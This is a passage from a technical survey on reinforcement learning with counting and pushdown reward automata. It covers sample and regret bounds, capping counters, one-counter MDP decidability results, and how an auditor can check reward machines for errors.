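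Trapasso and colleagues also prove a PAC-style bound on the number of steps at which QR-Max's policy is not nearly optimal. The bound depends on how many samples the algorithm must collect. Suppose it needs 39 samples per combination, as in their experiments, and the office task has four control states and a counter that never exceeds 66. R-Max on the product would need about 4.5 million samples, and QR-Max about 46,000. QR-Max would use 29,000 of these to learn the automaton's moves, one for each pair of grid cell and configuration. That number grows without limit if the counter does, but an agent that already has the automaton's table doesn't need those samples. The number of remaining samples, about 17,000, doesn't depend on the counter.

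The reply works less well in continuing tasks without discounting. For deterministic machines, Bourel and colleagues' algorithm also shares its estimates across machine states, and the main term of its regret bound replaces the full diameter with a restricted one, which only covers travel times between configurations that the machine could enter at the next step. In one of their examples, the machine's states form a circle with one event for each direction, much like a counter that wraps around. The full diameter grows with the number of machine states, but the restricted diameter does not.

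The bound still has a second term, the full diameter times √(T log T). For a counter that reaches n, this term exceeds T once n is greater than about √T, or 1,000 for a million steps. This threshold is much better than 32, but the robot's counter passes it after about 5,000 steps. The restricted diameter can also grow. In a repeating version of "N A's, one B, then N C's", an agent that does B too early, with the counter at k, needs k C's and then k A's to return to where it was.

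Some of this dependence on the diameter is unavoidable. Bourel and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret of √(D|S||A|T), up to a constant, that holds even if the agent knows the machine. Here S is the set of environment states and D is the diameter of the product. In the worst cases they construct, the diameter is at least six times the number of machine states, so a larger machine leads to more regret. Knowing the machine doesn't shorten the way back from a mistake. For example, a robot with 200,000 parcels on its truck still needs 200,000 steps to empty it. But these worst cases use specially designed finite machines, so they do not prove that a counter must cause this much regret.

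### With restarts, planning is the bottleneck

With regular restarts, the agent doesn't have to make a long return to earlier states. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (Lin and Zhang, 2024) studies episodes of exactly H steps with a known machine. Its algorithm gives the agent a bonus for trying actions it has rarely tried in a given environment state, whatever state the machine was in at the time. After enough steps, the regret is about √(H|S||A|T), apart from logarithmic factors, and the number of machine states appears only in those factors.

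The regret bound depends on the logarithm of the number of memory configurations, so it grows slowly as that number increases. With ten control states and one counter, an episode of 100 steps allows 1,010 configurations, whose natural logarithm is about 7. A stack of up to 100 bits has more than 10³⁰ possible contents, but the logarithm is still only 70. The bound is less useful for predicting how long training will take, because the simple formula holds only when T is at least H³|S|³|A|², which is about 20 trillion steps for the office grid. Lin and Zhang's experiments were much smaller. In warehouse grids from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5, their algorithm had less regret than a standard algorithm run on the product, and its advantage grew with the size of the grid and the length of the episodes.

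Their second result separates learning from the specification completely. The agent first explores without any rewards. It learns a set of policies, each trained to reach one environment state as often as possible, then follows policies chosen at random from this set and records the transitions. A planner can then use the recorded data to compute a policy for any history-dependent reward supplied afterwards. If this policy is within α of the best for the estimated environment, it is within ε + α of the best in the real one.

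This works because errors in the estimated probabilities have a limited effect on a policy's expected return, however much of the history the reward depends on. Suppose that for each state and action, these errors add up to at most 0.0001. Then over 100 steps, with a total reward of at most 1, the predicted return is wrong by at most 0.01. The same data would work for a reward defined by a finite machine, two counters or an arbitrary program, as long as the reward for each episode is computable.

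The number of episodes needed is proportional to |S|⁵|A|³H²G²/ε², where G is the largest possible total reward. For the office grid with H = 100, G = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10¹⁸ before constants and logarithms. This number does not depend on the size of the reward's memory, but the amount of computation needed for planning does. With four control states and one counter, planning backwards through a 100-step episode in the office requires computing about 4.4 million values, which is easy. With the 100-bit stack, the same method would have to go through more than 10³⁰ stack contents.

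The PAC theorem of Yang and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion for discounted rewards. They don't discuss counters, but a counting reward automaton that makes one move per event meets the theorem's condition, since a program can approximate the return by running the automaton for long enough and ignoring later rewards. The task is therefore PAC-learnable, even though the product of the environment and the automaton is infinite. The agent can return to the initial state at any time during sampling, so a drifting counter doesn't prevent learning.

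Yang and colleagues' proof treats every possible history up to the required length as a separate state. For 66 steps in the office grid, that is about 10¹⁷⁴ histories. They deliberately leave efficiency out of their definition of PAC-learnability, so the definition allows even a number this large.

They also prove a version that bounds the number of samples but not the computation. It assumes an oracle that supplies the exact return of any run, and requires only that runs that share a long enough beginning have nearly equal returns. Discounting with bounded rewards guarantees this even for an automaton whose silent transitions run an arbitrary program before each reward. A finite number of samples would therefore be enough to learn such a task, but no real agent could use them, because no algorithm can compute the rewards.

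### Keeping the counter stable

Learning is possible without restarts or discounting in some infinite MDPs if the state keeps returning to low values. Adler and Subramanian (2023), in *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, prove this for models of queues, where the state consists of d whole numbers with no upper limit. In one of their examples, two servers of unknown speeds share a single queue, and the agent decides when to use the slower server. The optimal policy uses it once the queue passes a certain length, so a single number describes the policy for infinitely many states.

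The algorithm samples a set of parameters from its posterior distribution, follows the best policy for those parameters for a while, and then updates the posterior. Its expected regret, averaged over the prior, is at most about dhᵈ√(|A|T), where h limits how much the total can rise in one step. This bound grows more slowly than T even though there are infinitely many states. The theorem assumes that an oracle supplies the best policy for each set of parameters, so the planning problem again has to be solved separately.

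The theorem also requires stability, meaning that every policy the algorithm might use must keep bringing the queues back down under every set of parameters the algorithm allows for. For example, if the warehouse robot loads with probability 0.4 and unloads with probability 0.6, the truck is empty a third of the time, and the robot returns to every value of its single counter infinitely often. High values are still rare. The truck holds 20 parcels in about one step out of 10,000, and 50 parcels in about one out of 1.9 billion.

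Adler and Subramanian assume that costs grow without limit as queues get longer, so a good policy has to keep the queues short, and therefore stable. A counting reward automaton can't impose such a cost, because its rewards are bounded and it only tests whether a counter is 0. Adler and Subramanian note that if rewards are bounded but increase with the state, the optimal policy will probably be unstable, since the agent gains by pushing the state ever higher. The warehouse task avoids this problem because alternating between loading and unloading is optimal and keeps the counter at 0 or 1. But in the two-counter task with no optimal policy, the agent can always do better by letting the counter climb further before stopping, so no single limit on the counter works for all the good policies.

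## Capping the counters to get a finite automaton back

The episode-length limit in Bester and colleagues' convergence theorem also caps the counters. If an episode has at most H steps and no table entry adds more than m to a counter, the cap is Γ = H × m. With k counters, the product then has at most |S| × |U| × (Γ + 1)ᵏ states. The cap doesn't change the task, because no counter can pass Γ before the episode ends.

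The proof has a small gap. The cap comes from a time limit, but the states of the product don't include the time. If episodes really stop at step H, the best action can depend on how many steps are left. For example, a robot with two steps left can't finish an errand that takes three. The guarantee therefore requires the step number to be part of the state, which makes the table up to H times larger. In practice, this matters little if H is much longer than the task.

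### One update for every configuration

Bester and colleagues' counterfactual Q-learning takes the extra updates that Toro Icarte and colleagues used with finite machines and extends them to machines with counters. After each real step, it updates one Q-table entry for every combination of control state and counter values up to the cap.

The published pseudocode needs two repairs. Its loop over counter values starts at 1, so it never updates the entries for a counter at 0, where the automaton for "N A's, one B, then N C's" gives its reward. This must be a mistake, since a proof in Bester's thesis starts the range at 0. The loop also includes the cap Γ, where an A would raise the counter to Γ + 1. The table has no entry for that value, and the pseudocode has no rule for handling it. This case arises only in the updates, because the counter never exceeds Γ in a real episode.

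The number of updates per step grows with the number of configurations. With episodes of 100 steps and increments of 1, a machine with two control states and one counter requires 202 updates per step, and one with three control states and two counters requires 30,603. Bester and colleagues suggest updating only the counter values that have come up. If neither counter ever exceeds 3, the larger machine needs at most 48 updates per step.

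This shortcut doesn't help when the counters take a huge number of values. In the maze task of Varricchione and colleagues, where the counters store the agent's route, plain Q-learning with a counting automaton learned the smallest maze (5 × 5), but counterfactual Q-learning learned none. Varricchione and colleagues think the extra updates slowed it down too much, since their number grows exponentially with episode length and each episode had a computing time limit.

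### What the experiments compared

Bester and colleagues tested their method in LetterEnv, a small grid in which some cells show letters. The agent sees its position and the letter there. The cell with the A changes to a B after N visits. In the main experiment, the agent had to visit A N times, then B once, C once, and D N times. They ran 40 independent trials and measured how many steps it took to learn a policy that solves the task. They trained one agent with a counting automaton that covers every N. For the reward machines, they used a separate machine and policy for each N, which took significantly more samples.

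The original experiment's design favours the counting automaton, because a single finite machine can also cover every N up to a cap if it has a state for each combination of control state and counter value. Bester's thesis compares the counting automaton with this finite machine and proves that the counterfactual updates contain the same information for both, so neither should learn faster. In 100 runs of 100,000 steps each, their learning curves were nearly identical, and both were well ahead of plain Q-learning. The savings in the original experiment therefore probably came from training one agent instead of several, and not from the counter.

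The paper also describes N as uniformly distributed over all natural numbers, which is impossible. If every number had the same probability, the probabilities would sum to either 0 or infinity instead of 1. The thesis uses a geometric distribution in its worked example and draws N from 1, 2 and 3 in its tabular experiments. The counter in those experiments never had to go above 3, so a reward machine with eight working states could have given the same rewards. The experiments show that the method works on small counts but don't test large ones.

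The office task needs two counters. The agent collects all the mail, makes one coffee for each item, and delivers everything. It fails if it breaks a decoration or makes the wrong number of coffees. The paper reports that, over five trials, counterfactual Q-learning with the counting automaton learned faster than the reward-machine methods in all cases. The thesis repeats the task with one to three items of mail and 100 runs. In those runs, both kinds of machine did much better than plain Q-learning, and the proof gives no reason to expect a difference between them.

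The counting automaton does have a clear advantage in size. It has three working states however much mail there is, while a reward machine that imitates it needs a copy of each state for every combination of counter values:

| Cap on each counter | States with one counter | States with two counters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 48 |
| 10 | 33 | 363 |
| 100 | 303 | 30,603 |
| 917 | 2,754 | 2,528,172 |

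A designer can leave out impossible combinations, such as more coffees than items of mail, but with up to 100 items, the coffee-making stage alone still has 5,151 combinations. People usually write a program to generate such machines, and Bester's thesis finds that these programs are much more complicated than the code for a counting automaton. A compact specification is easier to check for mistakes, even if the learning algorithm ends up with an equally large table.

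### What a search of the capped automaton can prove

Capping the counters makes analysis decidable again. With three control states and two counters capped at 917, a program can search the graph of all 2.5 million configurations for one that gives a reward. Bester's thesis uses the same kind of graph to calculate how far each configuration is from completing the task, and gives the agent small extra rewards for getting closer. In LetterEnv, counterfactual Q-learning with these extra rewards did better than every other method in the comparison.

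But if the search finds no reward, this proves only that the original automaton can't give one while its counters stay at 917 or below. It may still give one after a counter exceeds 917. When two counters simulate a program, they reach values so large that a cap of 917 would cut off the simulation almost immediately.

### How high a cap discounting requires

In a continuing task without an episode limit, the discount factor can supply the cap. If no reward exceeds 1, everything after step n is worth at most

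γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + γⁿ⁺² + … = γⁿ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 this is 100 × 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 0.01 at n = 917. A counter that starts at 0 and rises by at most 1 per step can't exceed 917 in 917 steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a cap of 917 therefore changes the value of any policy by less than 0.01, whatever the automaton does at the cap.

An environment with 100 states, combined with a 3-state automaton and one counter that ranges from 0 to 917, gives 100 × 3 × 918 = 275,400 product states, which is manageable. A second counter with the same range raises the total to 100 × 3 × 918², or about 253 million. With four actions, the Q-table then has about a billion entries and takes up 8 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. Counterfactual Q-learning would update about 2.5 million entries at every step.

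Halving the permitted error adds only 69 steps, but lengthening the horizon has a much larger effect. With γ = 0.999 and the same error of 0.01, the cap rises to 11,508, and the product with two counters has almost 40 billion states.

Even if every value in the capped model is accurate to within 0.01, the policy that looks best there may be up to 0.02 worse than the true best, because its value may be 0.01 too high and the best policy's value 0.01 too low. Raising the cap to 986 brings the possible loss below 0.01. Alternatively, if rewards are never negative, the automaton can give zero reward from the point where a counter would exceed the cap. The capped values are then never too high, so a cap of 917 is enough.

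Some tasks allow a much lower cap. For "N A's, one B, then N C's", the automaton gives a reward only once, at event 2N + 2. With γ = 0.99, the reward for N = 229 comes at event 460 and has a discounted value just under 0.01, so a cap of 228 is enough.

### What happens at the cap is part of the specification

If a counter can reach its cap during a run, the designer has to decide what happens next. The counter can stay at the cap, or the automaton can reject the run and give no further reward. The counter can also wrap around to 0, as unsigned integers do in C.

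Suppose the cap is 3 and the agent visits A five times. If the counter stays at 3, three C's after the B will earn the reward. If it wraps around, the five A's leave it at 1, and a single C is enough. If the automaton rejects the run, no number of C's will earn the reward. These three specifications differ, and none matches the original task.

The error may be acceptable if large counts are rare. Varricchione and colleagues ran a version of LetterEnv, using Bester and colleagues' code, in which each visit to A turns it into a B with probability 1/2. N exceeds K only if the A remains after K visits, so a cap of K is too low with probability 2⁻ᴷ. A cap of 7 is too low in 0.8% of episodes, and a cap of 20 in about one in a million. Even without discounting, a cap of 7 reduces the expected reward by less than 1%. But over 1,000 episodes, a cap of 10 has about a 62% chance of failing at least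 once.

The rule at the cap also affects whether anyone notices these failures. If the cap is 7 and the counter stays at 7 when more A's arrive, an agent that has seen nine A's gets its reward after seven C's. The training log could then show a 100% success rate while the agent fails the original task in 0.8% of episodes. If the automaton instead rejects runs that exceed the cap, they appear in the log as failures.

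This calculation assumes that the environment determines N. An agent that controls the count may get more reward by raising the counter to its cap. Suppose an office robot can take up to 50 shortcuts a day. Each shortcut gives a reward of 0.1 for the time saved, but knocks over a decoration, which raises the counter by 1. Putting a decoration back gives a reward of −0.2 and lowers the counter by 1. At the end of the day, the robot gets a bonus of 10 if the counter is at 0.

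Without a cap, the best policy is to take no shortcuts and collect the 10. A shortcut costs more to undo than it earns, and giving up the bonus to take all 50 shortcuts would earn only 5. A cap of 10 can change the best policy:

| Rule at the cap | Best policy under the capped automaton | Return with the cap | Return without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter stays at 10 | 50 shortcuts, then put back 10 decorations | 13 | 3 |
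| Automaton rejects the run | no shortcuts | 10 | 10 |
| Counter wraps around to 0 | 44 shortcuts, put nothing back | 14.4 | 4.4 |

When the counter stays at 10, the robot never has to undo shortcuts beyond the tenth, and it collects its bonus with 40 decorations still on the floor. Wrapping the counter around is even worse, because every eleventh shortcut resets it to zero.

Data from earlier runs might not reveal the problem. If the robot had never knocked over more than three decorations in a day, a cap of 10 would look generous. But training searches for policies with a high return under the capped automaton, and in this example the best ones go far past the cap. A cap of 50 would be safe because the robot can't exceed it in a day, and Bester and colleagues' cap is safe for the same reason. With a cap based on the discount factor, the agent may still reach the cap, but it can't gain more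 than the permitted error by doing so.

### Caps for long-run averages

Researchers studied such truncations, mainly for queues of unbounded length, long before anyone used them for reward automata. *Finite State Approximations for Countable State Infinite Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Flåm, 1987) proved that, for discounted problems, the optimal policy of the truncated process approximates that of the full process.

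Long-run averages are harder because rewards count however late they come. A cap can still work if the counter rarely gets high. The warehouse robot from earlier loads a parcel with probability 0.4 and unloads one with probability 0.6, so its truck holds more than 11 parcels in only 0.8% of steps. The robot earns 0.4 per step on average, and a counter that stops at 11 gives a calculated average of 0.398. *Bounded truncation error for long-run averages in infinite Markov chains* generalises this idea to other processes without decisions. It chooses a finite set of states with a bounded error by using drift conditions, which require the process to move back from high states on average.

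A planner also has to choose actions, and the best policy for the truncated process may not be the best for the full one. *The Computation of Average Optimal Policies in Denumerable State Markov Decision Chains* constructs a sequence of finite truncations whose average costs and optimal policies converge to those of the full process, and applies the construction to queues. Bricker's *MDP ASM* (2001) presents the approximating sequence approach, citing a 1999 book by Linn Sennott, and covers both discounted and average costs.

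A designer can't work out the error at a particular cap from convergence alone. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives explicit rates at which the error shrinks as the finite model grows, under Lipschitz conditions, which limit how sharply the model's components can change between nearby states. Sometimes the finite model can be exact. *Exact finite approximations of average-cost countable Markov Decision Processes* (Leizarowitz and Shwartz, 2007) constructs a finite process that has the same optimal average cost as the infinite one and behaves identically within the chosen set of states.

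No theorem of this kind can give a good policy for every counting reward automaton. In the two-counter task with no optimal policy, if the first counter is capped at K, the best policy plays A K times before its first B and earns an average of K/(K + 1) per step. Raising the cap brings this average closer to 1, but the policies converge to one that never plays B and earns nothing.

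## One counter in a random environment

A reward automaton with one counter can still reward "N A's, one B, then N C's" for every N. But it can no longer run arbitrary programs, because simulating them requires moving units between two counters. Analysis becomes decidable again, even with no upper limit on the counter. Finding the best policy is harder. Some versions of that problem have efficient algorithms, while others have been open for more than a decade.

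### Long runs can be shortened

Suppose a one-counter automaton has three control states and changes its counter by at most 1 per move. In some run, the counter climbs from 0 to a peak of 10 or more and later returns to 0. Each level from 1 to 10 then has a pair of control states, one from when the counter last leaves that level on the way up to the peak and one from when it first returns to that level after the peak. Only 3 × 3 = 9 pairs are possible, so two of the 10 levels, say 4 and 7, must have the same pair.

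One can then delete the moves that took the counter from 4 to 7 on the way up and those that took it from 7 to 4 on the way down. The control states still match at both cuts. Between the cuts, the counter is now three lower than it was. It never went below 7 there in the original run, so it now stays at 4 or above, and every zero test gives the same result. The shorter run is therefore a valid run of the automaton with the same ending.

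A similar cut works for runs that end with the counter above 0. Together, the two cuts show that if an automaton with |U| control states can give a reward, it can do so without its counter exceeding |U|² + |U|. With three control states, this limit is 12, which leaves 3 × 13 = 39 configurations to search. If none of them leads to a reward, the automaton can never give one. The cut fails with two counters because the deleted moves may also have changed the second counter, so deleting them could change the results of its later zero tests.

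Leslie Valiant and Michael Paterson proved in 1975 that equivalence is also decidable for deterministic one-counter automata, but the known upper and lower bounds on its complexity remained exponentially far apart. Böhm, Göller and Jančar closed the gap in *Equivalence of Deterministic One-Counter Automata is NL-complete* (2013) by proving that any two inequivalent automata differ on some word whose length is polynomial in their sizes. This makes the problem about as hard as finding a path in a directed graph. The result also applies to rewards if the automata read event-reward pairs, as in the construction of Xu and colleagues for finite machines.

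Silent transitions are also easier to handle with one counter. While the counter is above 0, the automaton's next silent move depends only on its control state, so within |U| moves either the counter reaches 0 or a control state repeats. If the counter is no lower at the repeat, the automaton will repeat the same loop forever, and if it is lower, the counter will eventually reach 0. A program can therefore detect an endless silent computation and always work out what a run earns.

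### Two meanings of "reaching zero"

*One-Counter Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2009) studies finite MDPs with a counter that each transition changes by at most 1. The product of a finite environment and a one-counter reward automaton is an MDP of this kind, and its control states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and an automaton state. Under discounting, capping the counter already gives approximate values. Research on one-counter MDPs mostly concerns undiscounted goals, such as maximising the probability that the counter ever reaches 0.

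It matters whether the counter may reach 0 in any control state or must reach 0 in a chosen one. Reward automata need the second version. In the automaton for "N A's, one B, then N C's", the run earns the reward when the counter is 0 in state u₁, but not in u₀, where every run starts. Automata that give a single reward while the counter is above 0 also fit this version, because an extra control state can then decrease the counter to 0.

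The results for the two versions are very different. Here the supremum is the lowest number that no policy's success probability exceeds:

| Question | Zero in any control state | Zero in a chosen control state |
|---|---|---|
| Does some policy succeed with probability 1? | polynomial time | exponential time, PSPACE-hard |
| Is the supremum 1? | polynomial time | open |
| What is the supremum, to within ε? | exponential time | open in the 2011 paper on approximation |
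| Does the supremum exceed a given number p? | open | open |

A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, so few researchers expect a fast algorithm for it.

When the goal is to reach zero in any state, Brázdil and colleagues prove that if the supremum is 1, some policy that ignores the counter attains it. From a high counter value, such a policy has to push the counter down without limit. It does so if, wherever the policy eventually settles, the counter doesn't rise on average and some path from a state back to itself lowers the counter. A fair random walk meets both conditions, but a policy that keeps the counter constant fails the second. In *One-Counter Stochastic Games*, Brázdil, Brožek and Etessami (2010) add an opponent who tries to keep the counter above 0. They show that the problem is then in both NP and coNP, so every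 "yes" or "no" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly.

### Why a high counter is easy to handle

When the supremum is below 1, there may be no optimal policy. *Approximating the Termination Value of One-Counter MDPs and Stochastic Games* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with two choices. "Continue" lowers the counter by 1 with probability 1/3 and raises it by 1 with probability 2/3. "Gamble" ends the game, succeeding with probability 1/2 whatever the counter value.

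Starting from 1, an agent that gambles at once succeeds with probability 1/2, and so does one that always continues. An agent does better by continuing until the counter reaches some higher level n and then gambling. This succeeds with probability 2/3 for n = 2 and 5/7 for n = 3, and the probability approaches 3/4 as n grows. No policy attains 3/4, because waiting for a higher level always improves the chance of success, but never gambling reduces it to 1/2.

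The 2011 paper proves that an algorithm can nevertheless compute the supremum to within any ε, along with a policy that comes within ε of it. The theorem covers only the objective of reaching zero in any control state. The proof uses the fact that a higher starting value never helps, since the counter has to pass through every lower value before it reaches 0. As the starting value grows, the supremum therefore falls towards a limit, which is the highest probability of driving the counter down forever if it could go below 0. Computing this limit takes polynomial time, and a policy that ignores the counter attains it.

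In the example, the supremum at level i is 1/2 + 1/2ⁱ⁺¹, so the limit is 1/2, which the agent can get by gambling. From level 6 upwards, gambling immediately loses less than 0.01 relative to the supremum. The algorithm can therefore solve a finite MDP with levels 0 to 6, in which reaching level 6 counts as a success with probability 1/2. From level 1, this gives 47/63, about 0.746, compared with the true supremum of 0.75.

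The difficult part of the proof is computing a sufficient level N for any one-counter MDP. Brázdil and colleagues set aside the control states from which the agent can certainly drive the counter down forever. After a technical change that removes policies whose counter goes nowhere, every policy that ignores the counter makes it rise by at least some amount d > 0 per step on average. Individual control states may still lower it. To compensate, the proof adds a constant z to the counter for each control state, chosen by linear programming so that

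counter + z − d × (number of steps)

never falls on average, whatever the agent does. To reach 0 after j steps, this quantity must have dropped by at least dj. Azuma's inequality, a standard bound for such processes, says that the probability of this is at most cʲ for some computable c < 1. A counter that starts at i needs at least i steps to reach 0, so for large enough i these probabilities add up to at most cⁱ / (1 − c), by the same sum as for discounted rewards.

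The required N can be exponential in the size of the MDP, but it grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

The finite model's accuracy depends on the value it assigns to its top level. Brázdil and colleagues criticise earlier work on queues for treating every level above an arbitrary cap as a dead end. In a fair random walk, the counter reaches 0 with probability 1 from any level. With a dead end at 10, the calculated probability from level 5 is 1/2. If the top level is instead assigned the correct limit of 1, the finite model gives the right answer.

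### A battery that must last until the goal

Suppose a robot stands at a charger with an empty battery. At each step it can charge one unit or leave. After leaving, it uses one unit at each step and finds the goal with probability 1/2. The robot fails if the battery runs out before it finds the goal. This is a version of an example from the 2009 paper. It requires a chosen state because an empty battery means failure only if the robot is still searching.

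If the robot leaves with k units, it succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so seven units are enough for 99%. The supremum is 1, but no policy attains it, because the robot risks failure whenever it leaves and never reaches the goal if it charges forever. The exponential-time algorithm for chosen states would correctly return that no policy succeeds with probability 1. Someone who read only that answer might reject a task that the robot can complete with 99.9999% reliability.

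Discounting restores an optimal policy but increases the risk that the robot runs out of power, because each extra unit of charge delays the reward of 1 at the goal. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to leave with three units, and the robot runs out of power one time in eight. With γ = 0.99, the best policy is to leave with six units, and the robot runs out one time in 64.

For battery tasks, the undiscounted supremum can also be approximated by an algorithm. Dantam and Mayr (2023), in *Approximating the Value of Energy-Parity Objectives in Simple Stochastic Games*, study agents that must keep their energy above 0 forever while meeting a parity condition, which is a general way of specifying what should happen in the long run. "Stay at the goal from some point on" is one such condition. If the robot stays at the goal once it gets there and uses no more energy, the two requirements together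 amount to reaching the goal before the battery is empty. (Their energy level must stay strictly above 0, so a robot that may arrive on its last unit needs one extra unit in the model.)

Dantam and Mayr's algorithm also replaces high energy levels with their limiting value. It allows for an opponent, but its running time is at least doubly exponential, so the theorem is mainly useful as proof that the problem is computable. The near-optimal policies need only finite memory, whereas a policy that must succeed with probability 1 may need infinite memory, even without an opponent. Whether such a policy exists is still decidable, and *Simple Stochastic Games with Almost-Sure Energy-Parity Objectives are in NP and coNP* (2021) proves that this question is in both classes.

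### Ending at exactly zero

More charge never hurts the robot, but many counting tasks require an exact number. For example, an agent that has loaded five parcels must unload five. The approximation proof fails at its first step for such tasks, because a higher counter value can make success less likely. Suppose an automaton alternates between control states x and y, lowers its counter by 1 at each step, and succeeds only if the counter reaches 0 in x. Starting in x, it succeeds from every even value and fails from every odd one, so its success probability alternates between 1 and 0 as the starting value grows and has no limit that a finite model could use at its top level.

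Brázdil and colleagues' 2009 algorithm for success with probability 1 relies on a repeating pattern. Each counter value has a set of control states from which some policy succeeds with probability 1. The set for value i + 1 depends only on the set for value i, since the counter must pass through i on its way down. With |Q| control states there are only 2^|Q| possible sets, so the sequence of sets eventually repeats. For ten control states, the repetition begins by counter value 1,024 and has a period of at most 1,024. The algorithm finds the pattern by trying the possible periods and sets.

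This method doesn't extend to probabilities below 1, which can take infinitely many values. A planner can still calculate better and better lower bounds by raising a cap on the counter and treating any run that exceeds it as a failure. These bounds approach the supremum because every successful run ends after finitely many steps and so reaches only finitely many counter values. But the planner lacks a general way to tell when the cap is high enough.

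The threshold question is open even when the counter may reach zero in any state. Piribauer and Baier (2023), in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, show that solving it would solve the Positivity problem, the problem of deciding whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever becomes negative, which has been open for decades. For example, if the first two terms are 1 and each later term is the previous one minus the one before that, the sequence begins 1, 1, 0, −1, so the answer is yes. Nobody knows an algorithm that works for every recurrence. Even one that handled all recurrences in which each term depends on the previous six would be a major breakthrough in number theory.

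Piribauer and Baier's proof builds MDPs in which the best choices depend on the signs of the sequence's terms. Without choices, the threshold question is decidable, even though the probabilities can be irrational. For example, if a counter falls by 1 or rises by 2 with equal probability, its chance x of ever reaching 0 from 1 satisfies x = 1/2 + x³/2 and equals (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

### Simpler policies and unknown probabilities

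*Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time* (Ajdarów, Main and colleagues, 2025) avoids the open problem by restricting the policies. It divides the counter values into intervals. Within each interval, the agent's behavior may depend only on its control state. "Charge below 7, leave at 7 or above" is a policy of this kind. The paper also allows patterns that repeat with a fixed period, which suit tasks that depend on whether a count is even.

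An algorithm can check whether one of these policies succeeds with at least a required probability, even if the target is for the counter to reach zero in a chosen state. It can also search for a good policy within limits on the number and length of the intervals. Both problems can be solved in polynomial memory, but when the target is zero in a chosen state, the search is NP-hard even with a single interval. If the search fails, a policy with more intervals might still succeed. A designer who already has an interval policy can verify it without capping the counter.

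All of these algorithms require the environment's transition probabilities. A learning agent doesn't have them, so it may be unable to determine how high the counter needs to go. If each search step finds the goal with probability 0.01 instead of 0.5, the robot needs 459 units of charge for a 99% chance of success, and with probability 0.001 it needs 4,603. As with LTL goals, the agent would need a lower bound on this probability. This problem is separate from Q-learning's failure on an infinite table, and giving the agent the reward automaton doesn't solve it.

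## Pushdown reward machines and policies that see only part of the stack

A counter can record how many moves a robot has made into a maze, but not which way it went. To retrace its path, the robot needs its moves in reverse order, which is the order a stack returns them in. The pushdown reward machine of Varricchione and colleagues is a reward machine with one stack of unlimited height. The control state, the event and the symbol on top of the stack determine the next control state, the reward, and the string of symbols, possibly empty, that replaces the top symbol.

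Their main example is a maze in which the agent has to find a treasure and then retrace its path to the start. Each event reports the direction the agent chose and whether it has just reached the treasure or the start:

| Control state | Event | Change to stack | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, searching | any direction | push the direction | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀, searching | any direction, reaching the treasure | push the direction | u₁ | 0 |
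| u₁, returning | opposite of the top symbol | pop | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁, returning | opposite of the top symbol, reaching the start | pop | u₃, finished | 1 |
| u₁, returning | any other direction | pop | u₂, failed | −1 |

If the agent reaches the treasure by going right, right and up, the stack holds "up, right, right" from top to bottom, and the agent must then go down, left and left. A finite machine would need a separate state for every route.

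A stack with only one kind of symbol above a bottom marker works as a counter. Its height is the counter's value, and the zero test checks whether the marker is on top. Varricchione and colleagues use this to turn any counting reward automaton with one counter into a pushdown reward machine. A stack with more kinds of symbol can do things one counter can't, but it still can't run arbitrary programs.

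### What an auditor can check

Suppose someone has to approve a pushdown reward machine before training starts. Computer scientists have studied deterministic pushdown automata, the accept-or-reject version of these machines, since the 1960s. Their results settle most of what an auditor would want to know:

| Auditor's question | Formal problem | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Can the machine ever give this reward or penalty? | emptiness | yes, in polynomial time |
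| Does every rewarded run obey a rule that a finite automaton can check? | inclusion in a regular language | yes |
| Could a finite reward machine give the same rewards? | regularity | yes |
| Do the old and new versions give the same rewards on every run? | equivalence | yes, but the known bounds on running time are enormous |
| Does the new version reward only runs that the old one rewarded? | inclusion | no |

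Scoring a given run is also easy. *Synchronizing Deterministic Push-Down Automata Can Be Really Hard* (2020) notes that a program can test in polynomial time whether a deterministic pushdown automaton accepts a given string.

Checking emptiness requires a more sophisticated method than it does for finite machines, because the shortest rewarded run can be extremely long. Suppose a machine has stack symbols z₀ to z₂₀ and a bottom marker. At each event, it removes the top symbol if that symbol is z₀, and otherwise replaces the top symbol zᵢ with two copies of zᵢ₋₁. If the stack starts with a single z₂₀ above the marker, the machine takes 2,097,151 events to clear it and can give its reward only after that.

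The algorithm avoids stepping through such runs by collecting triples (u, z, v). A triple means that from control state u with z on top of the stack, some sequence of events removes z, touches nothing below it, and leaves the machine in state v. Every table entry that pops a symbol gives a triple immediately. Another entry might move from u to u′ and replace z with x on top of y. If the algorithm already has (u′, x, w) and (w, y, v), it can then add (u, z, v), because the machine can remove x and then y.

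The algorithm stops when it finds no new triples. This must happen because there are only |U|² possible triples for each stack symbol. In the example, the triple for z₀ gives the one for z₁, which gives the one for z₂, and so on, so the algorithm gets to z₂₀ with 21 triples instead of two million events. It can then find every reachable combination of control state and top symbol, using the triples to skip the long stretches, and check whether any combination has an entry that gives a reward.

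*Saturation algorithms for model-checking pushdown systems* (2014) surveys a more general version that stores the triples as transitions of a finite automaton. This automaton reads stack contents and accepts exactly the configurations from which the machine can reach a chosen target. An auditor can also use it to check whether an agent partway through a run can still earn a reward and, if so, extract a sequence of events that leads to it. To check this for a particular environment, the auditor can replace each control state u with a pair (s, u), where s is the environment state.

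A machine can pass the emptiness test and still contain a mistake. In the maze, the published labelling function outputs the direction the agent chose even if a wall stopped it from moving. Suppose the agent goes right, bumps into a wall above it, and goes right again to the treasure. The stack now holds "right, up, right". On the way back, after one step left, the machine requires a move down. If the cell below is free, moving down takes the agent off its original path. If the agent walks straight home instead, it gets the penalty of −1. The machine still passes the test because other routes earn the reward.

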